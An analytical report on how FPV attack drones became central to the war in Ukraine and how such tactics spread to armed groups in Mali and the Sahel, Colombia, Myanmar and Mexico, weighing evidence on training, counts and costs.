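# The spread of FPV drone warfare from Ukraine to armed groups

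## FPV attack drones and how the war in Ukraine made them common

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that its pilot steers by live video from the drone's camera, usually while wearing goggles. Hobbyists developed FPV drones for racing and aerobatics. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies began to load them with explosives and fly them into vehicles, dugouts and people. The armies improvised at first, but within three years they were using these drones by the million. Insurgent and criminal groups in Africa, Latin America and Asia now use small attack drones too. It is hard to judge how much Ukraine influenced those groups, because the drone is only part of what Ukraine built.

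### Which drones count

An FPV attack is one-way, because the drone flies into the target and is destroyed in the explosion. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes the usual model as a fast, agile craft with four propellers that measures seven to twelve inches along each side and cannot hover properly or linger over a target. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, volunteered for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025.

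Unlike FPV attack drones, consumer camera quadcopters such as the Chinese-made DJI Mavic hover steadily, so armies use them mostly for observation. They can also make drop attacks, in which the drone releases a grenade or other explosive and flies back for another. Ukraine's heavy multirotor bombers, such as the Vampire, do the same with bigger loads.

Long-range one-way drones, like FPVs, destroy themselves on impact, but the two have little else in common. Russia's Geran-2, a version of the Iranian Shahed-136, flies hundreds of kilometres to hit cities and power stations. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, compares such drones to low-cost cruise missiles. Large military drones such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 are closer to ordinary warplanes because they fire guided missiles, land and fly again. Molloy counts three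 countries with armed drones in 2010 and more than 40 by 2024.

Official statistics rarely separate these types, so a percentage for "drones" usually includes more than FPV drones. Ukraine runs a points scheme that rewards units with equipment for verified hits. Molloy writes that, according to the scheme's data, the most effective strike system of 2025 was the Vampire, which drops its bombs and returns.

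### A single strike

A strike usually starts when the crew of a reconnaissance quadcopter spots a vehicle or a dugout and a commander asks the FPV team for a sortie. The team launches a drone, often from several kilometres away, and the pilot sees only the video from its forward camera. The cheap models in Jajcay's unit had no compass or satellite navigation, so a navigator followed the reconnaissance picture and gave the pilot directions by voice. Near the target, the pilot has to recognise it and steer the drone into it by hand, at speed. The video ends at impact, but if another drone is filming the target, its crew can see what happened.

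In good conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to impact. Oleksandr Pivnenko, who commands Ukraine's National Guard, wrote in Ukrinform's *Три хвилини на ціль* (2026) that the time between finding a target and hitting it is now shrinking to a few minutes.

Outsiders tend to underrate the skill needed to fly an FPV drone. Peterson, in *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War*, compares the touch it takes to playing the piano. Ukraine's basic course lasts about five weeks, but Jajcay thought its graduates still needed experience on the job. Proficiency took months, and even veterans flew into trees and power lines. Hills and tall buildings can block the radio signal, so the link is weakest close to the ground, where most targets are. About a quarter of the drones Jajcay's team received had a fault that kept them from taking off, so somebody also had to repair them or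 strip them for parts.

### From workshops to millions

Peterson traces Ukrainians' work on small commercial drones to 2014, when Russia invaded Crimea and eastern Ukraine. Soldiers and volunteers then had eight years of mostly static trench war in which to experiment before the full-scale invasion, which pushed them to expand this work. Artillery shells ran short at times, as Molloy notes, and FPV drones filled some of the gap. Ukraine was also short of soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that by early 2026 many front-line units had only 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and in some sectors no more than 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front.

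According to Molloy, whose figures for the growth are the most quoted, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. Molloy calls this an increase of 900 per cent, but the second figure is 900 times the first.

The figure of 4.5 million FPV drones for 2025 is somewhat doubtful. In March of that year Hlib Kanevskyi, a procurement director at the defence ministry, said that Ukrainian industry was "capable of producing" about that many during the year and that the ministry planned to buy them all (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine to procure 4.5 million home-produced FPV drones in 2025*, 2025). By December the ministry expected the year's deliveries to reach 3 million, nearly two and a half times the 2024 total (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Denys Shmyhal*). Analysts at OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre,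 also arrived at 4.5 million for 2025, but that total covered drones of every type, including a little over 2 million FPVs. Later accounts have probably repeated an estimate of capacity as a figure for output. Three million is the safer number, though it probably leaves out drones that volunteers and units bought themselves.

Molloy's figures for monthly use also need correcting. They rise from about 10,000 drones in 2024 to an average of more than 200,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure fits deliveries of 3 million a year, but the 2024 figure does not fit the ministry's numbers, which imply that roughly 1.2 million FPVs were delivered that year, or 100,000 a month. Use probably doubled between the two years rather than rising twentyfold. Growth has continued since, and Peterson cites a projected capacity of 7 million drones of all kinds for 2026.

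Estimates of the drones' effect have also risen. Molloy credits tactical drones with about 80% of battlefield casualties. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that drones accounted for more than 90% of all hits on Russian forces and had struck over 800,000 verified targets since January (Шподарева, 2026, *Дрони стали головною зброєю*, in Ukrainian). In September, after leaving office, Fedorov put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

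Fedorov was describing his own programme and counting all drones, not just FPVs. The count may also overstate drones' share of hits, because drone crews return with video of their hits, which mortar crews often lack, and the points scheme rewards that video with equipment. The broad claim still holds up. Jajcay, who had good reason to dispute it, accepted in 2025 that drones of all types caused roughly 60% to 70% of casualties.

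### Price per drone and price per hit

Jajcay complained that FPV drones were poor value for money. A sortie by his team used about $500 of materiel, while a mortar shell, or a munition dropped from a reusable drone, cost less than $100. By his count, 43% of the team's sorties ended with the drone reaching the right target and exploding. The rate fell to between 20% and 30% if he included missions the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or interference.

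At a 43% hit rate, a $500 sortie costs roughly $1,160 per hit, not counting drones that never took off. A refused mission does not raise that cost, because no drone is lost, but it means the weapon was unavailable when requested.

Even a hit could add little, because most of the team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or a munition dropped from another drone had already struck. Only a single-digit percentage of missions precisely hit a target that only an FPV drone could reach. If that share was 5%, each such hit cost about $10,000.

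Whether the mortar is cheaper depends on how often it hits. A $100 shell would have to hit its target about one time in twelve to match $1,160 per hit. Jajcay thought a good crew with observation could do the same work for less, but Peterson's figures suggest otherwise. In one sector in February 2026, artillery units had a targeting efficiency of 0.5% to 1.5%, compared with 50% to 60% for FPV units. At 1%, even a $100 round would cost $10,000 per hit. These figures weaken Jajcay's case but don't settle it, because they come from data that a drone operator posted online, concern artillery in general, and leave out what shells do without hitting anyone, such as keeping soldiers under cover.

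Jajcay's account also describes one team's experience in one sector of heavy fighting in the Donbas, during a period that has passed. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) responds to him directly, arguing that he was right to be disillusioned at the time but that his worst problem, jamming, now has a solution.

### Jamming and the cable

Jamming is radio interference that cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Enemy jammers brought down the drone in 31% of the sorties Jajcay's team flew. Another 3% of sorties failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least 3% more because another drone was using the same channel. Jajcay wrote that FPV operations became "effectively impossible" when jammers were running nearby.

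Those losses explain much of his low hit rate. If the 31% of sorties that were jammed had done as well as the rest, the team would have hit its target about 62% of the time. Peterson's 50% to 60% for early 2026 is close to that, although different units compiled the two sets of figures and may define success differently.

One remedy Axe describes is terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target a person has chosen. Another is to replace the radio link with a hair-thin fibre-optic cable that the drone unreels as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the video, so radio interference doesn't affect them. Fibre-optic drones can also fly into buildings and basements, where radio signals fade.

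Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, documented Russian fibre-optic drones on 7 March 2024. Molloy reports that Ukrainians copied the idea within a week, although one manufacturer told her that their company had built one in 2022, when the cable was extremely expensive. Russia was the first to adopt the technology on a large scale.

The cable also has drawbacks. The spool's weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry, the line can snag, and the pilot cannot easily circle or turn back. One of Molloy's interviewees said that in the woods of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. In 2025, Jajcay put the cost of a cable-guided drone at about double that of a radio-controlled one, and several operators he spoke to resisted using the cable-guided drones.

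Fibre-optic drones have nonetheless become more common. In January 2026 the Ukrainian analyst Serhii Melnyk said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) that they made up at most 15% of all drones along the whole front. The army received 374,000 of them through central contracts in 2025, and by April 2026 it had received a further batch equal to more than 92% of that total, according to defence ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). In September 2026 Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%* (2026) that they accounted for 70% of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

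That last figure probably comes from Pivnenko, since Vivdych's article includes the same video interview as LB.ua's *Олександр Півненко* (2026). It covers only the Guard, whose two leading corps hold hard-fought sectors near Kharkiv and in Donetsk region, so it can't be assumed to hold for the whole army. It is still good evidence of a shift away from radio control, because the Guard would be unlikely to have moved most of its drones to a heavier and more awkward type if radio control still worked well enough.

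### What an outsider can copy

The airframe is easy to obtain because it began as a civilian hobby product, and footage of attacks is even easier to get. An FPV drone films its own attack, which makes it well suited to propaganda. European Security & Defence's *Beyond the drone line* (2025) attributes part of the weapon's outsized fame to this, while acknowledging that the reputation has become more deserved over time. The videos also give a misleading picture of how the drones usually perform. Strikes like the famous ones, through an open hatch or a doorway, were rare exceptions in Jajcay's experience, and operators have little reason to publish footage of failed sorties.

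The supply system is much harder to reproduce. Ukrainian brigades can order from more than 180 FPV models on a state platform and receive them in ten days on average, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's review *45 billion from partners, over 3 million strike drones, more Ukrainian weapons*. But crews told Ukrainska Pravda that they had driven under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. The Ukrainian and Russian armies both depend on China for optical fibre, and its price per kilometre rose from $2.33 in 2025 to $5.83 in 2026, according to 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber-optic cable*.

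Crews' skills are harder to copy than drone parts. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) argue that the crew behind an uncrewed aircraft deserves the attention that usually goes to the machine, and the five-week courses and months of practice support their argument. Developers also keep redesigning the drones. Peterson estimates that a drone technology stays useful for weeks in this war, and most Ukrainian developers send technicians to the front to find out what has stopped working and change it.

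An armed group may not need all of this. Much of the redesign and nearly all of the cable are there because Russia and Ukraine jam each other so heavily. A group attacking a garrison that has no jammers could do a good deal of harm with the radio-controlled drones of 2023. The harder technology is spreading too. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) noted that Hezbollah was adopting fibre-optic drones in Lebanon by April 2026. However, few armed groups have Hezbollah's money or a state sponsor like Iran.

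## How FPV tactics reached armed groups in Mali and the Sahel

In April 2026, rebels in Mali filmed their own FPV drones diving at Russian vehicles. The Reuters investigation *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) took the videos as a sign that fighting skills from Ukraine had reached the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. That may well be right, but the videos' resemblance to footage from Ukraine doesn't show how the skills reached the rebels.

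The apparent spread of drone tactics from Ukraine to an armed group has several possible explanations. Ukrainians or Russians may have trained or equipped the group (direct transfer), or its members may have watched videos from the war and taught themselves (imitation). The group may also have developed armed drones independently, since consumer quadcopters are sold worldwide and the idea of dropping a grenade from one is easy to think of. Or it may have learned from the Middle East, where Islamic State fighters in Iraq and Syria were dropping explosives from commercial quadcopters in 2016 and 2017, most heavily in the battle for Mosul, years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

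Three tests help to tell these apart. The first is whether a group's attacks came after the method was in use in Ukraine. Almost every attack since 2023 passes this test, so it is useful mainly for ruling Ukraine out. The second is whether the group uses techniques particular to the war in Ukraine, rather than ones any quadcopter owner might try. However, it is hard to distinguish by method between a trained pilot and someone who has studied videos of the war. The third is whether anyone can trace people, training or equipment from one war to the other. This contact matters most because the other two tests are limited, but it is also the hardest to establish, since the people involved often have reasons to hide or exaggerate it.

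### The Azawad Liberation Front

The strongest case is the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a mainly Tuareg coalition that wants independence for northern Mali. It is fighting Mali's military government and its Russian backers, first the Wagner mercenary group and now Africa Corps, a paramilitary force under Russia's defence ministry. The Russian presence gives Ukraine a motive to help the FLA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes a 2023 promise by Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, to "keep killing Russians anywhere on the face of this world".

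An FLA spokesman, Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, told Reuters that Ukrainians had trained the separatists to use drones in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. About ten months later, in July 2024, the group's drone team made its first one-way attacks, during a battle with Russian and Malian forces at Tinzaouaten, near the Algerian border. Ramadane would not say which types of drone the group used, and Reuters could not determine who from Ukraine had helped. The course may have taught FPV flying or only observation and drop attacks.

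The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Targets Russian Forces in Sahel* cites another account, an October 2024 Le Monde report that Ukraine was supplying drones to the coalition that preceded the FLA. Le Monde's source, a person close to Ukrainian intelligence, said that some Tuareg had trained in Ukraine and that Ukrainian specialists had trained others in the Sahel.

Two years later, CNN's *Ukraine is fighting Russia anywhere it can* (Kottasová, 2026) described an elite group of Ukrainian drone operators working in the African desert. About 15 of them were with the FLA in northern Mali, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Opens New Drone Front Against Russia in Africa*, which summarises the CNN report. They trained fighters and helped plan operations but had orders to stay away from the front line. One operator told CNN that he received video from a rebel drone over the internet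 and told its pilot by radio where to fly. Ukrainians also said they had helped the rebels take the northern town of Kidal in April 2026.

The FLA told Reuters that Ukrainians had not been directly involved in its operations, which is hard to reconcile with an operator who gives its pilots directions by radio. The rebels have an interest in taking credit for their own victories and not looking like a foreign proxy, while Ukrainian intelligence benefits if people believe it can reach Russians anywhere. But both accounts include Ukrainian training, which is enough to meet the contact test.

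Ukraine's foreign ministry denies that the country supports armed groups. Its 2024 denial came after Andriy Yusov, a Ukrainian military intelligence spokesman, said that the rebels at Tinzaouaten had received all the information they needed, and after Mali and Niger cut diplomatic ties with Ukraine. The ministry rejected Le Monde's report as a Russian falsehood. On 2 November 2026 it again dismissed accusations by Mali and Niger that Kyiv "supports illegal armed groups". Neither Ukraine's military nor its intelligence services answered Reuters' questions.

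These denials come from diplomats, while the accounts of training concern military intelligence. 15min's *Kova prieš Rusiją persikelia į Sachelio dykumas* (in Lithuanian) reports that Ukraine repeated its pledge to fight Russia wherever it could, even in the Sahel, a few weeks before the latest denial. The denials are weak evidence against testimony from both the trainers and the trained. Russia's accusations add little evidence either. The defence publisher Janes quotes an Africa Corps statement that "Ukrainian and European mercenaries" took part in the April attacks at Kidal and Gao, but Africa Corps had just lost Kidal and had a strong motive to blame foreigners.

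The evidence on methods is more mixed. *From Donbas to the desert*, an AFP report published by eNCA, lists explosive drones and inflatable decoy vehicles among the tactics the Tuareg learned from Ukrainian intelligence. The decoys alone are weak evidence of Ukrainian influence, since armies used inflatable tanks in the Second World War.

*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026), a study for a Moroccan think tank, traces the FLA's progress in more detail. In February 2025 the group attacked an airport with a converted Chinese-made surveillance drone, which was not a typically Ukrainian weapon. In June it hit an Africa Corps convoy with an FPV drone carrying an anti-tank warhead. That weapon is highly typical of Ukraine, but anyone with internet access could have seen one. In September and October the group struck control sites for Mali's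 Turkish Bayraktar drones.

Fibre-optic control would be stronger evidence, because in mid-2025 it was still rare outside the war between Russia and Ukraine. Lyammouri and Milnes say the FLA had it in July 2025, about 16 months after Beskrestnov documented the Russian version, but their evidence that the group has used it in combat is weak. In April 2026 two FPV drones reached a Malian position at Aguelhok despite reported jamming. Lyammouri and Milnes infer that the drones were controlled by cable, but acknowledge that there could be another explanation.

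ADF's *Africa Corps Adds Drones in Mali* (2026) describes the Russians in Mali as taking up FPV attacks after the rebels had used such drones against them. The rebels therefore probably did not learn the tactics from them, even though the Russian army, like Ukraine's, uses FPV drones in huge numbers.

The FLA meets the criteria for timing and contact, and probably for method. There is good evidence that training was transferred directly, but the evidence for equipment comes mostly from Le Monde's report. Sergey Eledinov argues in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) that 15 specialists cannot raise the general standard of the rebels' fighters or change the character of the war. He is probably right about the war as a whole, but his argument is less convincing for drones, because drone units are small and a few good instructors could change one a great deal.

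### JNIM began on its own

The FLA's ally, Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), is al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel. It began drone attacks before the FLA did and has carried out far more. In September 2023, according to the conflict monitor ACLED, a JNIM quadcopter dropped two explosive devices on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither exploded.

Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that JNIM's first attack took roughly three months to prepare, so its members would have started around June. Reuters' chronology puts the Ukrainian course for the FLA separatists in about the same month. JNIM's members can't have learned the tactics from the FLA's trainees, who had barely begun the course or had not yet started it.

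JNIM's methods also show little evidence of Ukrainian training. The group mainly drops munitions from drones, as Islamic State did in Mosul and as both armies do in Ukraine, so the technique could have come from either conflict. By February 2025 JNIM was also flying FPV drones with improvised explosives over the town of Djibo in Burkina Faso, and in April it made its first clear one-way attack, on a military outpost in Togo. Footage from Ukraine had by then circulated widely for two years, so imitation is the most likely explanation for the FPV drones. The evidence doesn't show whether JNIM's early drop attacks were copied from Ukraine, copied from Islamic State or developed independently.

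The alliance with the FLA may have changed this since. Wójcik (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Intervention in the Sahel is Hurting Russia* that Kyiv's drone tactics are "already reaching the jihadists". Reuters could not determine whether JNIM had benefited from the FLA's training. Lyammouri and Milnes, whose data end on 3 July 2026, found that JNIM had shown no new capability in over a year and was relying increasingly on drop attacks, which would be odd if a more skilled ally were teaching it.

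However, analysts told Reuters in November that JNIM had stepped up its one-way attacks in 2026. The difference may be due to the later cut-off or to a different way of counting. On 28 September drones struck an Africa Corps convoy near Niono, in central Mali, at the start of a JNIM ambush that killed at least four Russians. Eledinov found nothing to link that attack to the FLA. JNIM and the FLA fought side by side at Kidal, so some skills could easily have passed between them, but nobody has yet shown that they did.

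### Trainers from the Middle East

The Islamic State affiliates also have a traced link, but to the war zone in Iraq and Syria and its networks rather than to Ukraine. UN experts reported in 2025 that Islamic State had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to share drone skills with its groups in the region, almost as many people as CNN counted with the FLA. This is direct transfer by the same standard, but the available accounts are much less detailed and don't establish what the trainers taught.

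Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which operates around Lake Chad, split from the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. *Eyes in the Sky* (Okpaleke, 2024) listed both among the groups already using drones to gather intelligence. According to Lawfare, ISWAP probably began experimenting with attack drones in 2022 or 2023 and carried out its first armed drone attacks in December 2024, using four drones modified to carry improvised grenades. Lyammouri and Milnes class one of these attacks as an FPV strike. The experiments may have begun before the trainers came, so ISWAP probably developed some of this capability on its own.

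ACLED has recorded only 15 ISWAP drone attacks since 2024. Reuters considers Islamic State's drone use in the region less sophisticated than the other groups'.

In January 2026 Islamic State Sahel Province, which is active in the borderlands of Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso, raided the main military airfield in Niamey, the capital of Niger. Heni Nsaibia, an ACLED analyst, called the raid "unprecedented" in Al Jazeera's *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* (2026). The raid is better evidence of the group's ability on the ground than of its skill with drones, because its own videos show fighters breaching the hangars with rocket-propelled grenades and mortars, and sources disagree on whether it used drones to attack or only to observe.

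### Two counts that nearly match

ACLED recorded 187 drone attacks by JNIM from 2023 to mid-November 2026, according to data Reuters published in November. Including attacks by the separatist FLA and its predecessors brings the total to 235 across four West African countries, which implies about 48 by the separatists. Lyammouri and Milnes count 245 incidents in seven countries from September 2023 to 3 July 2026, including those involving Islamic State affiliates.

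The two totals cover different groups, countries and periods, so their closeness is largely a coincidence and doesn't confirm either figure. They also aren't fully independent, because Lyammouri and Milnes draw on ACLED's reporting among other sources, and Milnes is one of the experts Reuters quotes. Both counts do support an order of magnitude of a few hundred attacks in about three years, most of them by JNIM.

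The number of drones used is tiny by Ukrainian standards. Most of the attacks in Lyammouri and Milnes's data involved one to three drones. Even at three drones each, the 245 incidents would have taken 735, about as many FPVs as Ukraine's defence ministry expected to deliver every two hours or so in 2025.

Lyammouri and Milnes write that the attacks they treat as milestones often did minimal damage and mainly showed what the groups were capable of. Reuters nevertheless credits drones with a major part in the rebels' resurgence and argues that governments have lost their former control of the air. Both can be true, since an army that has to watch for drones may move less and guard more even when few of them hit anything.

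### The attack at Gao

The largest drone attack yet came on 11 March 2026, when the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes call it the region's first "swarm" by an armed group, by which they mean only a large coordinated launch. In military usage the word often implies drones that fly themselves and communicate with one another, and Lyammouri and Milnes say in a footnote that the Gao attack doesn't meet the definition used by NATO. People flew these drones. There were 18 pilots, according to the journalist Wassim Nasr, so some presumably flew one drone in each wave.

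A Russian surface-to-air missile system reportedly shot down 12 drones, all in the first wave. A satellite image taken the next day showed no major damage at the airport, and the Malian army reported none. The second wave carried fragmentation munitions, which can kill people or damage light equipment without leaving marks visible to a satellite. Still, there is no good evidence that the attack achieved much beyond publicity and a test of the defences.

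Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the attack took about 8,600 hours of training, 180 practice drones and some 54 people to support the pilots. The training comes to nearly 480 hours per pilot, more than twice what Ukraine's five-week basic course would provide at 40 hours a week. On this basis, they suggest that the FLA may have begun preparing in July 2024, the month of its first attacks.

Lyammouri and Milnes estimated the training hours, which nobody observed. They worked backwards from the attack, using Ukrainian training figures adjusted for ten local conditions such as heat, dust and access to simulators. The pilot count comes from a single social media post, and the totals appear to rise in proportion to it. If there were 12 pilots rather than 18, the estimate would fall by about a third. The hours can't serve as evidence of Ukrainian influence, because the calculation assumes that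 the FLA's pilots learned in a broadly Ukrainian way.

### Are the groups short of drones or of pilots?

Lyammouri and Milnes conclude from this modelling that the groups are probably short of drones rather than skill. Between them, the groups have used every advanced tactic in the study, but none of them often. Ukraine developed the same abilities by using up drones on an industrial scale. That requires a mobilised industry or a state sponsor, and Lyammouri and Milnes say the Sahelian groups have neither. JNIM's reliance on drop attacks, which do not destroy the drone, fits this explanation.

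Their evidence doesn't clearly separate the two. They attribute the small number of FPV strike runs in the FLA's Kidal footage, only four, to a shortage of operators as well as to problems with supply and reliability. The FLA may also have flown runs that it didn't publish. Drop attacks take less piloting skill than steering an FPV into a moving vehicle, so JNIM's preference for them could equally reflect a lack of skill.

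Lyammouri and Milnes also rated the pilots' skill where reports allowed it. From 2024 to 2025, the share of attacks flown at a basic level fell from about 71% to 43%, while the share at an advanced level rose from 3% to 16%. The improvement is large, although the ratings rely partly on footage that the groups chose to release. The 2025 figures suggest that skilled pilots were still scarce. According to Ukrainian figures that Lyammouri and Milnes use, skilled pilots hit their targets two to three times as often as novices.

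The shortages of drones and skilled pilots are also connected, because pilots learn by crashing drones. A group that can't spare 180 drones for practice won't have many good pilots. Supply is therefore probably the deeper problem, but "inventory, not capability" puts it too strongly. The claim that no group has a state sponsor is also hard to reconcile with reports that Ukraine has trained the FLA and sent it drones, although 15 specialists are far less support than Iran gives Hezbollah.

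### How often defenders fought back

Lyammouri and Milnes appear to contradict themselves about how often defenders used counter-drone measures. They twice count ten incidents out of 245 in which troops used dedicated measures (interception, jamming or surface-to-air missiles), but they describe Gao as the only documented case in which an active counter-drone system engaged the drones.

The statements are consistent if Gao is one of the ten cases. Lyammouri and Milnes probably meant that Gao was the only case involving a real air-defence system, as they write elsewhere. The missiles were used at Gao and the only reported jamming was at Aguelhok, but Lyammouri and Milnes don't explain what happened in the other eight cases. They write that every other success came from ordinary gunfire, which suggests either that those eight attempts failed or that some of them overlap with the gunfire cases.

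Troops fired small arms or aircraft guns at drones in another 18 incidents and definitely brought one down in only five. Defenders therefore took action against drones in at most 28 of the 245 recorded incidents, or about 11%. The true share may be higher, because armed groups seldom publish footage of drones they lose. But armies like to announce the drones they shoot down, so there are unlikely to be many successes missing from the record. Drone pilots in the Sahel have rarely faced the kind of jamming that Jajcay's team met in the Donbas.

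## Drone use by armed groups in Colombia, Myanmar and Mexico

Armed groups in Colombia, Myanmar and Mexico all attacked with drones before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war can't be why they started. It may still be why their attacks later became more frequent, or why some of them took up FPV drones. There are claims that Colombian and Mexican groups sent members to Ukraine to learn drone warfare, and that Ukrainians went to Myanmar to teach it.

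### Colombia's rise from a handful of attacks

Colombia's main users of attack drones are the National Liberation Army (ELN), a left-wing guerrilla group, and factions of the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) that rejected its 2016 peace agreement. ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026) dates the first drone attacks by armed groups to 2018. ACLED recorded one such attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026), and the number of municipalities affected rose from 12 in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

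The rise came after FPV drones had become common in Ukraine, so the timing is consistent with imitation. The methods are weaker evidence of it, because most of the attacks in 2024 and 2025 involved cheap commercial drones that armed groups had modified to carry or drop explosives, as Islamic State was already doing in 2016. Camilo Mendoza, a retired Colombian air force major, said in Latin America Reports' *Colombia's top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones* (2026) that the groups "have learned a great deal from Ukraine". But he attributed drones' success in both countries to their low cost, which would have attracted Colombian groups even without the war in Ukraine.

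The newest drones are better evidence of Ukrainian influence. Mendoza said in June 2026 that the groups were using FPV and fibre-optic drones, and General Hugo López, the commander of the armed forces, said his troops were dealing with "wire-guided drones". Nobody has published a count of either type, so they may still be a small part of the total.

President Abelardo de la Espriella, who took office on 7 August 2026, instead describes the increase as retaliation for his security crackdown. That may be true of some recent attacks, such as the one in November that killed four soldiers on patrol in Tibú, near the Venezuelan border. But it can't explain the whole increase, because attacks had already more than doubled by May, when Gustavo Petro was still president.

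### Colombia's conflicting counts

The Ideas for Peace Foundation, a Colombian think tank, counted 323 drone attacks between January and September 2026, or about one every 20 hours. This was 95% more than in the same months of 2025. El Espectador's *Colombia podría registrar hasta 140 ataques con drones* (2026) gives the same rate and says the attacks are concentrated in Cauca, in the south-west, and Catatumbo, the border region that includes Tibú.

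The foundation's figures imply about 166 attacks in the first nine months of 2025, more than the 149 ACLED recorded for the whole year. The defence ministry counted 333 in 2025, more than twice ACLED's total, even though its definition appears to be narrower. Latin America Reports describes the 333 as attacks that hit their targets or caused damage. But the army knows about attacks on remote posts that no journalist reports. ACLED also combines strikes on the same place on the same day into one event and records strikes during a battle as part of the battle. If ACLED applied those rules in Colombia, they would explain some of the gap.

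The ministry's own figures are also inconsistent. It reported 61 attacks in 2024, which would bring the total for the two years to 394. But Ynetnews' *Colombian cartels send recruits to Ukraine to master killer drones*, which relays a Financial Times report from August 2026, gives the ministry's total for the same two years as 264. The lower number may cover only attacks on the security forces, since the casualties listed with it, 15 dead and 153 wounded, are all soldiers.

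The death tolls are even harder to compare, because the ministry leaves out civilians and Colombia's ombudsman apparently doesn't. The ombudsman counted 21 deaths in 121 attacks from January to May 2026, according to Confirmado's *Los ataques con drones han aumentado un 146 % en Colombia* (2026). Compared with the ministry's 15 deaths in 264 attacks, this would mean that the average attack had become three times as deadly. A count that excludes civilians would omit the first recorded death from a drone attack in Colombia, that of a 10-year-old boy in 2024, when a drone dropped a grenade on a football match in Cauca and wounded 12 other people.

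The growth rates vary just as widely. The ministry's figures show a rise of 445% from 2024 to 2025, the ombudsman's show 146% for the first five months of 2026, and Expreso's *Más territorio y más drones* (2026) cites 132% from another study by the Ideas for Peace Foundation. All the counts show attacks at least nearly doubling within a year, but they probably can't establish more than that.

### Did Colombian groups train in Ukraine?

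The best evidence comes from Taras Palianytsia, an officer at the Ukrainian defence ministry's recruitment centre for foreign volunteers. He told the Financial Times that a Colombian serving in Ukraine's forces had found that several Colombian applicants had links to criminal organisations at home. The centre screened them out and sent them back. Palianytsia was in a position to know, but he was describing people the centre had turned away, and a recruit with criminal links may have come for the pay rather than on a group's orders.

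The other testimony is anonymous. A Colombian drone operator on the southern front said that cartel recruiters were looking for people who could learn to assemble and fly FPV drones. A Colombian aid worker in Ukraine said that "former paramilitaries, former guerrillas and former soldiers" were learning to operate drones there together. By this account, the men had already left those forces, and many such men leave Colombia because foreign armies pay better. The press had already reported in 2025 that Ukraine was investigating whether Latin American criminal groups were placing members in foreign volunteer units, but this shows only that officials suspected it.

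Armed groups in Colombia could gain FPV drone skills by hiring returning veterans of the war in Ukraine, without sending anyone there themselves. An estimated 500 Colombians have died in the war. Many more must have served, and some of the survivors will go home knowing how to fly FPV drones.

Attempts to learn drone skills in Ukraine are fairly well documented, but there is no traced case of someone who learned there and then flew drones for a Colombian group or taught its members. In Mali, by contrast, the rebels' own spokesman described the training. The drone operator on the southern front also said that Colombian groups had begun to use FPV drones but still lacked some of the technical knowledge common in Ukraine, which would be surprising if many trained members had already returned.

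### Colombia's countermeasures

Pedro Sánchez, defence minister until August 2026, said that the military had "neutralized" 96% of attempted drone attacks in 2025 by jamming or destroying the drones. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's other figures. If the 333 successful attacks were the remaining 4%, armed groups must have attempted more than 8,300, or about 23 a day. The ministry could reach that number if it counted every suspicious drone that troops detected, including those on surveillance flights, but more likely the two figures come from different counts. Either way, successful attacks rose more than fivefold that year by the ministry's own account.

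The government has also tightened restrictions on drone imports. In late November 2026 police in the south-western city of Pasto seized three 3D printers, which they said a workshop had used to make drone frames, propellers and parts for explosive devices. They arrested five suspected members of the Central General Staff, the largest FARC dissident faction. Mendoza told the Associated Press that armed groups now found it easier to make drones than to import them. One workshop is weak evidence for such a general claim, and the printed parts that police listed did not include motors or electronics, which the makers presumably still had to buy. The import limits may have made drones harder to get without making them scarce.

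In October 2025 the army set up a battalion dedicated to countering drones, which the ministry called the first in Latin America. In January 2026 Petro's government announced a national anti-drone shield, estimated to cost $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion. The shield still had no contract in November, according to The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia's Defences* (2026), and De la Espriella's government has abandoned it as neither financially nor technically viable. His defence minister, Jorge Mora, said the project had "no secured funding", although Ynetnews reports that the previous government had approved about $271 million for the first stage. Mora has an interest in blaming his predecessors, but the lack of a contract supports his main point.

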